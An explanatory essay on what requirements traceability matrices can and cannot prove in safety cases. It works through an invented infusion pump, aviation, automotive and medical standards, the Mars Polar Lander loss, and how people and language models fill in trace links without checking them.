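# Requirements traceability and what it can prove in a safety case

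## What a traceability matrix is and why safety cases use one

A requirements traceability matrix is a table that links each system requirement to the parts of the design that should meet it and the tests that should check it. Engineers keep these tables for aircraft, cars, medical devices, spacecraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. Regulators and assessors use them to judge a system, and developers use them in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

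A requirement states what the system must do or a property it must have. A design element is an identifiable part of the design, such as a circuit, a software module or a valve. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, places the two in separate documents. In its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the requirements specification describes what the software will do, and the design specification describes how.

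A trace link is a recorded connection between two items. *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), a report from a seminar of traceability researchers and people who build safety-critical systems, adopts a definition of it as an association between a source artifact and a target artifact. An artifact is anything a project produces and stores, such as a requirement, a diagram, a source file or a test result. A link can be as simple as an identifier typed into a table cell.

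### A matrix for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug or other fluid into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. The pump below is invented, and a real one would have far more than four requirements.

| ID | Requirement | Design element | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Deliver fluid within 5% of the set rate | D2 (motor controller) | T3 |
| R2 | Sound an alarm within 10 seconds of detecting a blocked line | D5 (pressure monitor) | T8 |
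| R3 | Stop the infusion within 1 second of detecting an air bubble | D7 (bubble monitor) | T12 |
| R4 | Warn the user when the battery has less than 30 minutes left | D9 (battery monitor) | T15 |

Every requirement in the matrix is linked to a design element and a test, so coverage, the share of requirements with at least one link, is 100%.

Forward tracing follows the links from a requirement toward the finished product, such as from R3 to D7 to T12, and reveals requirements that nobody built or tested. Backward tracing runs from T12 to D7 to R3 and reveals parts and tests that no requirement calls for. *SWE-052*, the traceability entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires links in both directions and explains how one table can serve for both. The team fills in the columns from left to right as the project moves along, extending the forward trace with each new column. Reading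 a row from right to left then gives the backward trace.

NASA calls a design element with no parent requirement an "orphan". Suppose the pump's software contains a module that logs drug names, but no requirement mentions logging. The project team and the assurance staff would have to discuss whether the pump needs the module. If it does, they add the missing requirement; otherwise, the module is extra complexity and one more place for something to go wrong. An empty cell in the test column points to the opposite problem, a requirement that no test covers.

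Real matrices are more complicated than the pump's. One requirement can lead to several design elements, and one test can serve several requirements. Some requirements have no parent because they arise from a design decision. For example, two software components may need an agreed interface that no system-level requirement calls for. NASA wants a justification for each requirement without a parent. The handbook also recommends making one team member responsible for the matrix, because maintaining the links can take a lot of work.

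Much of the matrix's everyday value comes when something changes. If the pump's developer shortened the limit in R3 from one second to half a second, the row would show which module and test may also need to change.

### Verification, validation and hazards

Verification is checking that something meets its stated requirement, and validation is checking that the requirement is the right one for the intended use. For example, measuring whether a pump stops within one second is verification, while finding out whether one second is fast enough to protect a patient is validation. The FDA similarly defines verification as confirming, by objective evidence, that the output of a development phase meets the requirements that went into that phase, and validation as establishing that the specifications fit the users' needs and the intended uses.

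Tracing is mainly a verification activity. The FDA lists "traceability analyses" among the verification activities, along with testing, code inspections and design reviews, and describes them as running in both directions between requirements and design, and between design and source code. It also includes traceability among the many good practices that together help support validation.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Air in the pump's line is a hazard because it can reach the patient's bloodstream and block a vessel. In the FDA guidance's pattern for tracing a hazard, the developer numbers it, then lists the requirement that controls it, the matching part of the design specification, and the tests of the single unit, the units together and the whole system. If the trace is too cumbersome for the risk assessment, the developer may put it in a separate document. The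 pump's entry for air in the line would lead to R3, and from there to D7 and T12.

In the same passage, the FDA says it wants developers to verify that they have implemented each risk control and that the control reduces the risk. They can do this by tracing the hazard to the specific verified controls, including tests with pass or fail results.

NASA also requires hazard links even where it drops others. It requires six sets of links for software classes A, B and C, including links from requirements to design and from design to code. For Class D, it drops the design and code links but still requires links from requirements to hazards, to verification and to non-conformances (recorded failures to meet a requirement).

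### What the standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices ask for

DO-178C is the main standard for software in aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a still-active circular from the US aviation regulator, recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. The standard grades software by the consequences of failure, from Level A, which requires the most trace links, to Level E, which requires none. At the higher levels, the links run from system requirements through two layers of software requirements to the source code, with further links to the tests.

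DO-178C also requires "reviews and analyses" to ensure that the high-level software requirements satisfy the system requirements, including the safety-related ones, as quoted in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* by NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. They also describe the most common way to conform to software safety standards in general, which includes reviews and analyses "to show traceability and refinement". The *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023) is a form for peer reviewers working to DO-178C. A named reviewer marks each question yes, no or not applicable, and a column cites the relevant passage in the standard or in other guidance. One question is whether the trace data are under configuration management, meaning control over versions and changes.

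Graydon and Holloway point out that DO-178C aims at correctness, meaning software that behaves as specified. It assumes that a separate safety analysis of the whole aircraft has already supplied the requirements, and it excludes all safety analysis from its scope. If the pump were an aircraft part, DO-178C would govern the path from R3 to T12. The separate safety analysis would have to show that air in the line is dangerous and that stopping the pump within a second deals with it.

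ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes hazard analysis. The edition in force is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). ISO is preparing a replacement, and on October 14, 2026 it opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which covers managing and verifying safety requirements. Semiconductor Engineering's *Traceability of Functional Safety Requirements in Automotive IP SoCs* quotes the central rule that each safety requirement must refer to its source one level up, and either to the requirements derived from it one level down or to its realization. According to *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025), other parts of the standard require links from hardware and software safety requirements to the corresponding architectural designs. The same paper notes that ISO 21448,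 which covers the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, calls traceability "desirable" but sets no specific requirement for it.

ISO 26262 is looser about review. Assessors should consider whether a developer has adequately implemented traceability in both directions, but the standard does not specify how, according to Electronic Design's *Making ISO 26262 Traceability Practical* (2022). Developers therefore define their own process. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes the chip maker's process for software in Ada and SPARK, two related programming languages. Engineers link each requirement on a software unit up to the architecture. If they cannot prove a requirement mathematically, they also link it to unit tests and to a document explaining how the design satisfies it. Someone other than the author must carry out every inspection and review. Where a tool has proved that the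 code meets a formally stated requirement, NVIDIA omits the links to design and tests because it considers the remaining risk too small to justify them.

The FDA guidance dates from June 14, 2023, replaced a 2005 version, and is still current. An added cover note explains that the agency's revised quality rule took effect on February 2, 2026, and that some of the guidance's terms, such as "design controls", no longer appear in that rule. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the law another way. The FDA recommends Enhanced Documentation where a software flaw could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, assessed before any risk controls are applied, and Basic Documentation elsewhere. A pump that could push air into a vein would very likely fall in the Enhanced group.

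Under either level, the developer describes how it links user needs, requirements, design, tests and risk controls. Under Enhanced Documentation, it also submits the design specification, with enough detail for the FDA to understand how the design traces back to the requirements. The guidance is fairly explicit that a reviewer should conclude that the documented design "correctly and completely implements" all the requirements. That standard concerns content, so a table with no empty cells only partly meets it. Design records that a developer creates long after the work could also raise concerns for the FDA about whether the developer had control of its design process.

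### Two reasons to prescribe traceability

Guidelines in many safety-critical industries prescribe traceability for two reasons, according to Cleland-Huang and colleagues. The first, an indirect one, is that trace links are a sign that the team followed good practice. A team that can connect each of the pump's tests to a numbered requirement has presumably written down its requirements and planned its tests against them, and a team with those habits is more likely to build a sound pump.

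The second, more direct reason is that the links should show that the team explored specific hazards, identified the ways the system could fail, and designed and built it in what the Dagstuhl report calls a "demonstrably rational way". A reader can pick one hazard, such as air in the line, and follow it to the thing that stops the pump, rather than forming a general impression of the team.

How much a single row matters depends on which of these reasons applies. A few mistakes matter little if the matrix is meant to show good habits, because a table of five hundred links with ten bad ones still comes from people who bothered to trace. As evidence about air in the line, the matrix is only as good as its R3 row. Cleland-Huang and colleagues say that traceability demonstrates a rigorous process "when correct", and they report a significant gap between the traceability that guidelines prescribe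 and what manufacturers deliver.

The indirect reason fits how most of these standards work. Graydon and Holloway note that no requirement in DO-178C directly measures what the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct. Each one concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether the developer reviewed the requirements or reached a given level of test coverage. Traceability is attractive for the same reason, because an assessor who cannot repeat years of engineering can still follow a row in a table.

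### Where the matrix enters a safety case

A safety case, in the usual definition that Graydon and Holloway repeat, is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Its claims are statements that the developer wants the reader to accept, such as "the pump is safe enough for adult patients on a hospital ward". The evidence is the material that supports the claims, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The developer breaks large claims into smaller ones until a test report or an analysis can support each one.

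Not all standards require a safety case. ISO 26262 requires one and specifies some of the evidence it must contain. A DO-178C project instead produces a Software Accomplishment Summary. In its software guidance, the FDA asks for a risk management file with a plan, an assessment and a report.

*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes how tracing leads into the safety case under ISO 26262. Developers analyze the hazards and set a safety goal for each serious one. They refine the goals into functional safety requirements, then into technical requirements that refer to particular components, and then into separate software and hardware requirements. The safety case has to show that the system meets every safety goal, which it does by eventually linking each goal to evidence. The evidence can be test results, an analysis, the output of a model checker (a tool that searches a model of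 the system for violations of a stated property) or an expert's opinion.

One branch of the pump's safety case would claim that the risk from air in the line is acceptably low. The argument would be that the team identified the hazard, wrote R3 to control it, built D7 to meet R3 and ran T12 to check the result. The evidence would be the hazard analysis, the design document for D7 and the report on T12.

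The matrix can serve this argument as an index or as evidence. As an index, it leads a reader from the claim about air bubbles to the right test report among hundreds, and the reader then opens the report and judges it. Cleland-Huang has proposed focusing tracing on this kind of use by linking hazards, claims and evidence, rather than creating the links between almost every pair of artifact types that certifiers now tend to prescribe. The matrix serves as evidence when a safety case claims that the developer has implemented and tested every safety requirement, and cites the full table as proof. The reader may then never open the report on T12, and the claim depends on what an entry in a cell can establish.

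## What a filled-in link establishes and what it leaves open

The pump's row for air in the line runs from R3 to D7 to T12 with no empty cell. In the design document for D7, the bubble monitor checks for air once every 2 seconds. In the procedure for T12, a technician injects a bubble into the line and confirms that the alarm sounds, but does not check whether the motor stops or how quickly.

R3 allows the pump 1 second. A bubble that arrives just after one check goes undetected for almost 2 seconds, until the next check. If bubbles arrive at random moments, half of them go undetected for more than a second, so the pump would break its limit at least half the time even if the motor stopped instantly. It would still pass T12 every time, because the alarm eventually sounds.

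Nobody has falsified anything here. D7 really is the part of the pump that deals with bubbles, and T12 really does exercise D7.

### Four questions about one row

Anyone who wants to rely on the row has to settle four separate questions:

1. Does a link exist?
2. Is the link correct, meaning that the linked item really bears on the requirement?
3. Does the design, as built, satisfy the requirement?
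4. Is the requirement the right one for the use?

Coverage measures only whether links exist. A script can calculate it by counting filled cells, and the result would still be 100% if somebody swapped D7 with D9, wrongly linking the battery monitor to the air-bubble requirement. *Advanced Traceability*, a chapter of the book *Requirements Engineering*, uses coverage to measure how far a team has got with its tracing at one stage of a project. That is a sensible use, but coverage doesn't prove that a system is safe.

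Someone has to read both ends of a link to judge whether it is correct. The link from R3 to D7 is correct. The link from R3 to T12 is doubtful, because the test measures the alarm and R3 is about stopping the infusion. A pump that never stopped the infusion could pass T12.

Variable names are a poor guide to which requirement a piece of code implements. In *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software*, Denney and Fischer describe navigation code that a program generated for NASA's Constellation project. To calculate the Mach number, the code divides a variable called "sin_theta" by the speed of sound. The name suggests the sine of an angle, but the generator had reused the variable to hold the vehicle's speed. Matching names to requirements would have produced a wrong link here. Denney and Fischer conclude that they cannot trust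 links that a code generator supplies, and that documentation built on wrong links would mislead its readers.

Whether a design satisfies a requirement depends on the design's content, and in the pump's case on two numbers that appear in different documents. It also depends on what the requirement means. R3's wording is "within 1 second of detecting an air bubble". So far, that second has been counted from when the bubble reaches the sensor, as the people who analyzed the hazard intended. A programmer could just as easily count it from when the software registers the bubble. On that reading, D7 may well satisfy R3, but the patient still receives the same air, and the fault is in R3, which sets no limit on how long a bubble can go unnoticed.

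Safety often depends on whether the requirements themselves are right. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines five spacecraft losses and argues that almost all software-related aerospace accidents involve flawed requirements, where the software did what its designers intended but the intended behavior was unsafe. Part of the evidence is a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came most often from differences between the written requirements and the ones the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Because the study covers only errors caught in testing on two projects, it does not show what share of accidents flawed requirements cause. It does suggest that a team could trace its requirements perfectly and still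 leave a large source of danger unaddressed.

### Satisfaction arguments

A cell with D7 in it records that somebody connected D7 with R3. The reason for the connection usually stays in that person's head.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out what a full reason has to contain. It involves three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world outside the machine.
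- The specification, S, describes how the machine must behave at its boundary with that world, in terms of signals and events that the two share.
- The environment assertion, E, is a fact about the world that holds whatever the machine does. Other writers call this domain knowledge or a domain assumption.

Jackson writes the relationship between them as

E, S ⊢ R

which means that anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R without knowing anything more about the environment.

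One of Jackson's examples is an elevator controller. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor in the shaft. Where the car stops also depends on facts about the elevator. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor goes off. A controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brakes wear and the car coasts for 12 inches, the software still meets its specification, but the car stops almost 4 inches above the floor and passengers trip over the step.

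The same is true of the pump. The hospital wants no dangerous amount of air to reach a patient, but the software can only send a stop command when the sensor signals. To conclude that this command protects the patient, the developer has to assume that the sensor reacts to every bubble large enough to matter, that fluid stops moving when the motor does, and that the tube between the sensor and the patient can hold whatever the pump moves before it stops. If a ward uses a shorter tube, the pump can fully meet R3 and still push air into a vein.

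Zave and Jackson developed the framework in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave says it can be used to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements work. By that standard, a table of links is incomplete because it contains neither the assumptions nor the deduction.

A satisfaction argument supplies them. It is a written explanation of why the linked items together meet the requirement, including the assumptions made. *Advanced Traceability* calls attaching such an argument to each requirement "rich traceability" and calls links on their own "elementary traceability". In one of its examples, a military vehicle must cross a kind of ground called terrain type 4A. The elementary version links this to three system requirements: the vehicle must drive all its wheels, have at least 25 cm of ground clearance and weigh no more than 1.5 tonnes. A non-expert reader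 cannot tell whether those are enough, or where the 1.5 tonnes came from.

The rich version records that the terrain is soft wet mud that can support half a tonne per axle, and that the vehicle will have three axles. The weight limit is therefore 1.5 tonnes. If a later designer removes an axle, the limit should fall to 1 tonne, but every link in the original table would stay in place.

The method also distinguishes items that are all necessary from items that are alternatives. In another of the chapter's examples, a cooker has to boil 10 litres of water in 4 minutes, and the requirement links to an electric plate, a gas ring and a pressurized gas supply. Either the plate alone or the ring with its gas supply would be enough, but the bare links look like a list of three things to build.

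Written assumptions are most useful when conditions change. *Advanced Traceability* attributes a series of accidents on the New York subway to an outdated assumption about trains' stopping distance. The trains grew heavier over the years while the signalling software stayed the same, until it no longer met its requirements.

Leveson gives a better-documented case, the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity always fitted into a 16-bit number. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed. The project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the requirements, which made it harder for reviews and tests to reveal the false assumption that the velocity would still fit.

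Teams can write the same kind of argument for a test. Whoever fills in the T12 cell would have to explain why a sounding alarm shows that the pump stops within a second, and would probably notice that it does not.

Satisfaction arguments take a lot of work. On the modernization of Britain's West Coast railway, a team of two to five engineers spent about three years maintaining some 500 of them, or very roughly three to seven working days for each. *Advanced Traceability* reports that the added confidence was well worth the effort. However, it does not count the errors that the arguments exposed, and added confidence is an awkward measure of success when the concern is that people are already too confident. A satisfaction argument can also be wrong or copied from the row above, but unlike a bare link, it gives a reviewer something specific to disagree with.

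### How much a full table should change a reader's mind

Two calculations with invented numbers give a feel for the sizes involved.

Take a chain of four links, from a hazard to a requirement, then to a design element, to the code and to a test. Suppose that each link is correct 95% of the time and that errors occur independently. The probability that the whole chain is right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

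Almost one chain in five therefore contains an error, even though someone who sampled single links would find 95% of them correct. The assumption that errors are independent is somewhat pessimistic. If no chain ever contained more than one error, 80% of chains would be correct. If errors always affected whole chains, perhaps because one tired engineer filled in a whole row, the figure would be 95%. Real errors probably cluster to some degree, which would put the figure in between.

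The other calculation is about satisfaction. Suppose a reader begins 70% confident that a design meets its requirements, and the developer then produces a full matrix. How far the reader's confidence should move depends on how much more often good designs come with a full matrix than bad ones do. Customers and regulators expect a full matrix in either case, so say that 98% of good designs have one and 95% of bad designs do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

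(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.686 / 0.971 ≈ 0.71

The full matrix has raised the reader's confidence by about one percentage point.

Now suppose that the developer produces a real check instead, such as timing the motor after a bubble enters the line. Good designs again pass 98% of the time, but only 20% of bad ones do:

(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.686 / 0.746 ≈ 0.92

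The same arithmetic is easier to see with 1,000 designs, of which 700 are good and 300 are bad:

| What the reader learns | Good designs | Bad designs | Chance that the design is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The matrix is full | 686 | 285 | 71% |
| The matrix has a gap | 14 | 15 | 48% |
| The design passed the real check | 686 | 60 | 92% |
| The design failed the real check | 14 | 240 | 6% |

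Different starting figures would give different percentages, but the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. That ratio is 98 to 95, or about 1.03, for the full matrix, and 98 to 20, or 4.9, for the real check. Evidence with a ratio close to 1 should hardly change a reader's confidence, however many pages it fills. A matrix that leaves its reader 90% sure would be an example of what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness, in which a safety activity gives confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems.

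### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

On December 3, 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned its antenna away from Earth, as planned, to prepare to enter the Martian atmosphere, and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to investigate the loss. The board published its findings in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

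The lander was to come down on rocket engines and cut them within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, to avoid tipping over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to signal contact. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive positive readings as a touchdown. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, and the jolt tended to set off the sensors. In tests these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings.

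The engineers had written a system requirement that should have dealt with this. Sampling would begin before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor steady, but the software was not to use the data until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, later changed to 40 meters. According to JPL, the altitude limit was meant to protect against failed sensors and possible false signals. The engineers did not mention either danger in the requirement. When the team copied the touchdown requirements into the flight software specification, it left out the altitude limit.

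The finished software recorded a false touchdown when the legs unfolded, setting a flag to "true" that it never cleared. At 40 meters it ran a health test, which rejected any sensor that was already signalling contact. The false signal had ended long before, so the sensor passed. Because the flag was still set, every condition for cutting the engines was now met. The lander would have been moving at about 13 meters per second and would have hit the ground at about 22. The team preparing the next lander fixed the fault by adding one line of code to clear the flag.

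JPL's report sets the system requirements beside the software requirements and marks the missing limit with a cross. The limit was one sentence in a numbered requirement, and the sentence on sampling rate in the same requirement did appear in the software specification. A matrix with one row per numbered requirement would therefore have shown a link in that row and 100% coverage.

A faithful copy of the limit might not have been enough either. The software did wait until 40 meters before it let the sensors shut down the engines, so a reviewer who knew the limit but not its purpose could have concluded that the code complied. But a reviewer who knew about the false signals would have asked what happens to a signal that arrives early. On Leveson's reading of the accident report, the designers or a reviewer might have discovered the missing requirement if they had known the reason for it. The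 board thinks a test of the altitude limit could also have caught the error.

Somebody knew the reason, because a test of the legs on June 16, 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line without considering those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error hid the sensors' response. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. In another test, the software correctly handled a simulated sensor stuck permanently on, which gave the engineers some confidence that it worked.

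In the weeks before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior technical experts at JPL listed a premature touchdown signal as a way the mission could fail. After the lander's builder, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, described the software's design and testing to them, they had no remaining concerns.

The board called premature engine shutdown the probable cause of the loss and saw "little doubt" about it. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the next lander's legs in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one sensor gave a false signal long enough to have cut the engines. But the board could not prove that this happened on Mars. To save money, the project had chosen not to transmit data during the descent, so no record exists of the sensor signals or the engine shutdown, and the conclusion assumes that the lander was still working properly when its final descent began.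 SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other failures that the board considered plausible, including damage to the heat shield from a micrometeoroid and a landing site that the craft could not survive. The lesson for tracing holds whichever failure destroyed the lander, because the missing limit and the faulty code are both on record.

### What an unchecked matrix still reveals

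An empty cell or an orphan design element is informative even if nobody has checked a single link, which answers much of the criticism of traceability. NASA's handbook calls full test coverage of the requirements "virtually impossible" without some form of tracing. This is hard to dispute on a project with thousands of requirements, because no engineer can keep them all in mind.

The invented numbers support them as well. A gap lowers the reader's confidence from 70% to 48%, while a full matrix raises it by only one point. A gap is easier to believe than a filled cell because developers have every reason to fill in a cell and none to fake an empty one. Only 29 designs in 1,000 have gaps under those numbers, but the matrix takes little time to scan and shows the reader exactly where to look.

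Even the Mars Polar Lander example partly supports the case for better matrices. If the team had given the altitude limit its own row, the cell for the matching software requirement would have been empty, and somebody might have asked why. *Advanced Traceability* recommends that each requirement contain only one statement, and a team that followed this advice could have found the omission without knowing anything about sensors or legs.

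That would have restored the missing sentence, though not the reason behind it. NASA ran into a similar limit on its Orbital Space Plane project, where the contractors' traceability matrices did not fully address why the requirements existed or how the contractors had allocated them. The documents also lacked clear organization, which hampered the milestone reviews. A search for gaps would miss the pump's flaw, because R3 has a design element and a test. An empty cell is a useful warning only if the team leaves it empty when it has nothing suitable to put there, and filling it with an identifier takes just a few seconds.

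## How links get filled in without being checked, by people and by language models

A matrix can fill up with unchecked links without anyone being dishonest. An engineer who is short of time and cannot close out a project while a cell is empty will usually find something to put in it.

In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, Gotel and Finkelstein reported in 1994 on studies involving more than 100 practitioners. They distinguished tracing a requirement back to its origins, before it entered the specification, from tracing what happened to it afterwards. For the pump, the origins would include who chose one second for R3 and why, while D7 and T12 came afterwards. Gotel and Finkelstein thought a single solution was unlikely to cover both kinds of tracing.

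Cleland-Huang and colleagues credit Gotel's early work with identifying four causes of poor traceability: weak coordination, a lack of perceived benefits, pressure to get to market, and inadequate tools. They still saw the same problems about 20 years later.

The main reason people fill in links without checking them may be that they see little benefit in the links. Participants in the workshop behind *Grand Challenges of Traceability* pointed out that a developer who commits code to close an issue benefits immediately, whereas a trace link may not bring any benefit until certification. The engineer who types D7 into the R3 row gains nothing from it that day, and the person who needs the link may be an assessor two years later.

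### Links made in bulk before an audit

Practitioners told Cleland-Huang that teams often add traceability as an afterthought, mainly to comply with the rules. Suppose the pump's developer has 400 requirements, no links, and a submission due in a month. The manager exports the requirements to a spreadsheet with two empty columns, for design and test, and gives two engineers a week to fill them in. For each row, they search the project's documents for the requirement's main words, enter the best match, and go to the next row. A search for "air bubble" immediately returns D7.

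The engineers have 80 hours for 800 cells, or 6 minutes each. That is plenty of time to find D7, but probably not enough to read its design document, notice that D7 checks for air every 2 seconds, and compare that interval with R3.

Checking a link properly can be slow. In *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions*, Dearstyne, Rodriguez and Cleland-Huang (2023) report that a knowledgeable traceability researcher needed about an hour to understand how the two ends of one link were related. The link came from CM1, a set of requirements and design descriptions for a NASA instrument that researchers often use to test tracing tools. An expert on the instrument would probably need far less time, and links in simpler projects would be quicker to check.

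Tracing after the fact has some advantages. The workshop participants preferred to have one or two members of the project team do it, rather than whoever was free, although they warned that missing links take a lot of effort to find and fix. Dearstyne and colleagues found demand for it outside safety-critical fields. Many companies there record no links during development, then want them at the end to confirm that they have met every requirement, so the people filling in the table know what answer the company hopes for.

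### Whole documents, stale links and suspect flags

The quickest way to fill in a cell is to name a whole document. If every row of the pump's matrix pointed to a 180-page software design description, coverage would be 100% and no link would be obviously wrong, because the part that deals with air bubbles, for example, is presumably somewhere in the document. Backward tracing would stop working too, because the module that logs drug names, which no requirement calls for, is in the same document and would never show up as an orphan.

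Tools sometimes encourage people to fill in links without checking them. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "soft links", which point to an engineering model as a whole rather than to the affected element inside it. Tools often fall back on soft links when different programs produced the two ends of a link. Engineers then have to work out by hand what a change affects.

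A specific link can also be correct when someone makes it and become wrong later. Suppose a new release of the pump's software moves bubble detection into the pressure monitor, D5, so that D7 only writes a log. The R3 row doesn't change, so it still lists D7.

Tracing tools are meant to catch this by marking a link as "suspect" whenever someone modifies the item at either end. An engineer is then supposed to look at both ends and either confirm the link or correct it. But the tool flags a spelling correction in the same way as a redesign. A tidy-up of the pump's design documents might flag 200 links, of which perhaps 10 need attention. Reviewing all of them at 10 minutes each would take about 33 hours, while selecting the whole list and clearing it takes a few seconds. The table doesn't show which of these the engineer did, so after a bulk clearance the 10 links that needed attention appear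 to have been checked and confirmed.

Even an engineer who looks at the link may check only that it points to the right design item. If the developer shortens the limit in R3 to half a second, the tool flags the link to D7. The engineer sees that D7 is still the bubble monitor and clears the flag. The link is still correct, but the engineer has not checked whether D7 can meet the new limit.

### Partial tables that certifiers accept

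In a talk at the seminar, Cleland-Huang put some of the blame on certifiers, who demand links between almost every pair of artifact types with only a weak rationale. These links add up quickly. A project with eight types, such as hazards, system requirements, software requirements, design, code and three levels of test, has 28 possible pairs.

Developers often cannot see why they need so many links, so they deliver only some of them. Certifiers tend to accept the result, which teaches developers that they can deliver less than the rules prescribe. An earlier study of medical device submissions to the FDA, which Cleland-Huang worked on, found that adequate traceability was rare.

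A certifier who accepts a partial table may be sensible, since 10 checked sets of links are worth more than 28 unchecked ones. But the reason for an omission usually isn't recorded, so a later reader cannot tell whether the developer left out a set of links because it was pointless or because the work behind it was missing. Developers also learn that the table is a formality, which gives them little reason to spend an hour on a single link.

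Gotel and Finkelstein had already suggested that engineers could reduce the burden by doing more of their requirements work on computers, so that more of the trace information came as a by-product of their main activities. Cleland-Huang makes a similar proposal, for example requiring developers to tag each work request with the code they wrote for it. This removes the rush before the audit, but a developer in a hurry can still pick the wrong tag.

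### Honest documentation written afterwards

A team can still write its documents in a different order from the one the textbook prescribes. Parnas and Clements (1986) defend doing so in *A rational design process: How and why to fake it*. In their ideal process, designers derive a program systematically from a precise statement of the requirements, with a good reason for every step. They argue that nobody will succeed in designing a real product that way, but that a team can still write the documents such a process would have produced.

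Parnas and Clements point out that mathematicians do much the same. A published proof is usually polished and quite different from the first one its author found, which makes it better for readers.

In the 1985 version of the paper, Parnas and Clements say that the documents give reviewers something to examine before coding starts, serve as a reference for programmers, and guide later maintainers. They consider such documents much more valuable than the usual "afterthought" documentation, provided that the team keeps all of them up to date.

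The team fakes only the order of events. Readers of the documents may think that the pump's designers wrote R3, thought carefully and arrived at D7, when they actually built D7 after two failed attempts and wrote R3 later. This misleads readers about the project's history, but the description of the pump can still be entirely true, whereas an unchecked table can be wrong about the pump itself.

Reconstructing the reasons can also reveal a mistake. According to a University of Washington lecture slide on the paper, *Rational design process*, a team that cannot reconstruct its reasons probably has an unclear design. Trying to explain D7 would expose its flaw, as writing a satisfaction argument would, but typing "D7" into a cell would not. Parnas and Clements also say that designers should mark any information they lack as missing, in the place where it belongs, whereas an engineer filling in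 a table before an audit is under pressure to leave no blanks.

Their defence has a limit in safety cases. An honest reconstruction can be good evidence about the product, but it is poor evidence that the team followed a careful process, because the team did not follow the process the documents describe. A developer who submits one should tell the assessor when and how the team wrote it. The FDA's concern about design records created long after the work is reasonable on this point, even if the records are accurate.

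### How a language model proposes links

A language model can fill in the same table in minutes. In the simplest method, a program pairs every requirement with every design element, sends the text of each pair to the model with a yes-or-no question, and adds a link if the answer is yes.

Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, show that a model's answers about links depend heavily on how the question is worded. When they first asked GPT-4o mini whether two items from CM1 were linked, it tended to answer yes for most pairs. One pair consisted of a requirement to load and dump large blocks of memory in stages and a description of how the flight software starts up. The model classified them as linked because starting the software supports its other functions, a reason that would link startup to nearly everything in the instrument.

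Asking whether the design element "fulfills" the requirement worked better, but the model still made mistakes. For example, one requirement was for a module to put data into a ring buffer, a block of memory that a program reuses from the start when it reaches the end. The model linked this requirement to a general description of how ring buffers work, which is on the same topic but does not fulfill the requirement.

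Adding the word "directly" to the question raised the share of proposed links that were right from 38% to 49%, and the model found as many of the true links as before. Telling the model that it was an expert in software traceability, and that the items came from an aerospace system, helped it find more. But when Alturayeif and colleagues gave the finished prompt to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, it rejected nearly every pair and found only 6% of the true links. They suspect the word "directly" caused this. The models answered only "yes" or "no", so a reader of the finished table would not see how the prompt's wording or the choice of model had affected the links.

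### How researchers score the links

Researchers score a model by comparing its links with a list prepared by people, which the researchers treat as correct. Precision, P, is the share of the model's links that are on the list. Recall, R, is the share of the links on the list that the model found. A model that links everything to everything has perfect recall but very low precision. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that the model wrongly links.

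Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number. The F1 score weights them equally, while the F2 score favours recall:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Tracing research tends to favour the F2 score, which weights recall above precision, because a reviewer can delete a wrong link but may never notice a missing one. This reasoning holds only if someone reviews the links.

Alturayeif and colleagues tested their method on four sets of links. Their best setup gave GPT-4o mini two example pairs, one linked and one not.

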